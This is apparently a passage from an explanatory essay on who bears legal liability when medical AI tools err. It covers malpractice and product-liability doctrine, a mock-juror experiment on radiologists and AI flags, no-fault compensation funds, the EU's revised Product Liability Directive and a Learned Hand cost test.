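He could sue the doctor for malpractice. He would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances, and both sides usually call medical experts to establish it. The missing alert is a poor excuse if he had obvious signs of sepsis, but she may have done nothing wrong if the signs were subtle. The standard can also change once most emergency doctors use a reliable sepsis model, and a doctor who works without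 one may then have to explain why.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but its liability is less clear for the many American doctors who are independent contractors. It can also be negligent itself in how it chooses equipment, maintains it and supervises its use. The man's lawyer would ask who chose 6 as the threshold and whether anyone tested it on the hospital's patients. Those questions would be harder to answer for a hospital that ignored published evidence about the model than for one that had checked and found 6 a sensible compromise.

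He could bring a product liability claim against the developer, arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. These claims are hard to win. Courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, although this is changing. Many states require proof that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult without access to the model. The learned intermediary doctrine often lets a maker meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices that went through premarket approval, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). That protection rarely extends to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have used.

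The hospital's contract with the developer may then shift the cost again. If the hospital agreed to cover the developer's legal losses, it could pay for a fault in software it can't inspect. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be accountable for them. He said that in most states, health care providers remain liable when they use an AI tool.

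### The doctor's bind

A doctor who follows a wrong AI verdict may be liable because she should have known better. If she overrules a correct one, the patient's lawyer will tell the jury that even the computer detected the problem. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position.

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,334 US adults who acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the AI software's role varied between versions. The table shows how many jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

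| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Jurors sided with the patient about 17 percentage points more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI flag than when she had used no AI. Agreeing with a wrong verdict didn't protect her much, since 50.0 percent sided with the patient in that case, compared with 56.3 percent without AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 79 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour, compared with about 65 percent when the AI had missed it too or wasn't used. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made less difference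 in the lung cancer case.

The participants read short written cases, whereas a real jury hears experts, sees the scan and has to reach a verdict together, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The study also covers only missed diagnoses, but real trials are one-sided in the same way, which makes the result more worrying. If a radiologist rightly ignores 50 false alarms, those patients don't take her to court, but a patient whose correct alarm she ignores may sue her. Her safest course is to act on every flag, including the half that are wrong, which leads to unnecessary scans and biopsies for patients.

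With treatment, the pressure can run the other way. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that a doctor who gives standard treatment is usually safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something better. If she follows an unusual recommendation and it goes wrong, she risks liability. So the law encourages her to use the AI mainly to confirm what she would have done anyway, even though it is most useful when it recommends something else.

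The experiment suggests a simple improvement, which is to tell jurors what share of the software's flags are false alarms. When jurors knew that half were, the penalty for overruling the software in the brain bleed case disappeared. Courts can give jurors this figure only if somebody has measured it, which is another reason for hospitals to keep records of disagreements.

### Who should pay

If liability stays with the clinician, patients know whom to sue, and American doctors generally carry insurance. The clinician also has a reason to be careful. But the people who choose the threshold or train the model face no such pressure, and even a careful doctor will sometimes accept the system's mistakes because of automation bias. The AMA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. That is a sensible test, though the AMA represents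 doctors, and the test would probably often spare them liability.

Some makers of autonomous systems accept liability for errors. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended. This promise is easier to make for a narrow system than for a general chatbot. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, also has malpractice insurance. Anderson may be right that this is a sign more companies will accept a share of liability, but insurance policies have limits and exclusions.

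In October 2026, groups of doctors and hospitals wrote to the FDA urging that developers bear responsibility, Vaidya reports. The agency could make companies test and monitor their products, but it doesn't award damages to patients. To make developers pay damages, the groups would need state courts, legislatures or Congress.

Developers, hospitals and doctors could also share liability, which Anderson said Utah was considering. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and blames the developer for half of the harm, the hospital for 30 percent and the doctor for 20 percent. In some states each pays only its own share, so if the developer is a bankrupt startup, the patient loses $500,000. In others the patient can collect the full amount from any of the three, and the hospital may have to pay for the developer's mistake. Shared liability therefore works much better if developers must carry insurance.

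A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, paid for by a tax on each dose, and New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries this way. A fund suits errors that nobody could have been expected to prevent. IDx-DR missed some people with eye disease in its main trial although everyone did their job, and such patients would get nothing under a law based on fault. A levy to finance the fund might be affordable. If one prescription renewal in 100,000 caused harm costing $100,000, the levy would be $1 per renewal, though that is a quarter of Doctronic's $4 price.

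The fund would still have to decide whether the software caused the harm, since a patient whose eye disease was missed might have lost her sight anyway. A flat levy would charge a careful company as much as a careless one, so the fund should charge more for products with worse records.

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect, including one caused by an update under its control, even if it took all reasonable care. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively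 difficult to prove because of the technology.

This removes several of the obstacles in the American example. The man who lost a leg wouldn't have to argue over whether software is a product, and the company would find it harder to win by keeping the model secret. He would still need to show a defect, meaning that the software wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. One missed case doesn't prove that, because a system with a published sensitivity of 87 percent is expected to miss 13 percent of cases. And if the model gave a reasonable score but the hospital set the alert threshold too high, the product may not be defective. National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

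### Whether liability should follow the right to decide

It seems fair that whoever has the authority to make a decision should be liable for it. This works well for an autonomous system whose maker controls everything from the questions to the prescription. It also works for a doctor who knows the software is usually right, has nothing to add, and overrules it anyway.

It fails for patients. A woman has the final say over whether to take a drug, but if she agrees because the software gave her the wrong risk, and she had no way to discover the mistake, few people would hold her responsible for it. The doctor who never received the sepsis alert is in much the same position. She could examine the man, so she should answer for her examination, but she had no control over the alert threshold.

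It would be better to hold people liable for the errors they could have prevented at a reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a version of this as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if the cost of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the harm (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. Suppose a full evaluation costs $400,000 and would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm at one small hospital, so the hospital isn't negligent for skipping it. If the developer sells the same model to 100 such hospitals, it is clearly negligent for skipping an evaluation that could prevent up to $10 million of harm. The hospital should still be responsible for what only it can check, such as its alert threshold and whether anyone responds to the alerts.

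On this principle, an insurer that disciplines staff for departing from a prediction should be liable for the predictions, even if a physician signs each denial. UnitedHealth would not be liable on this ground if, as it says, the physicians decide freely.

This principle is harder to apply than one based on who had the final say, because a court has to reconstruct which version of the software was running, what data it received, who set the threshold, whether an alert appeared and why the doctor disagreed with it. Hospitals and developers hold nearly all of these records, so the law should require them to keep them and should count missing records against them. Otherwise the doctor will be the easiest person to blame, because her name is in the patient's chart.
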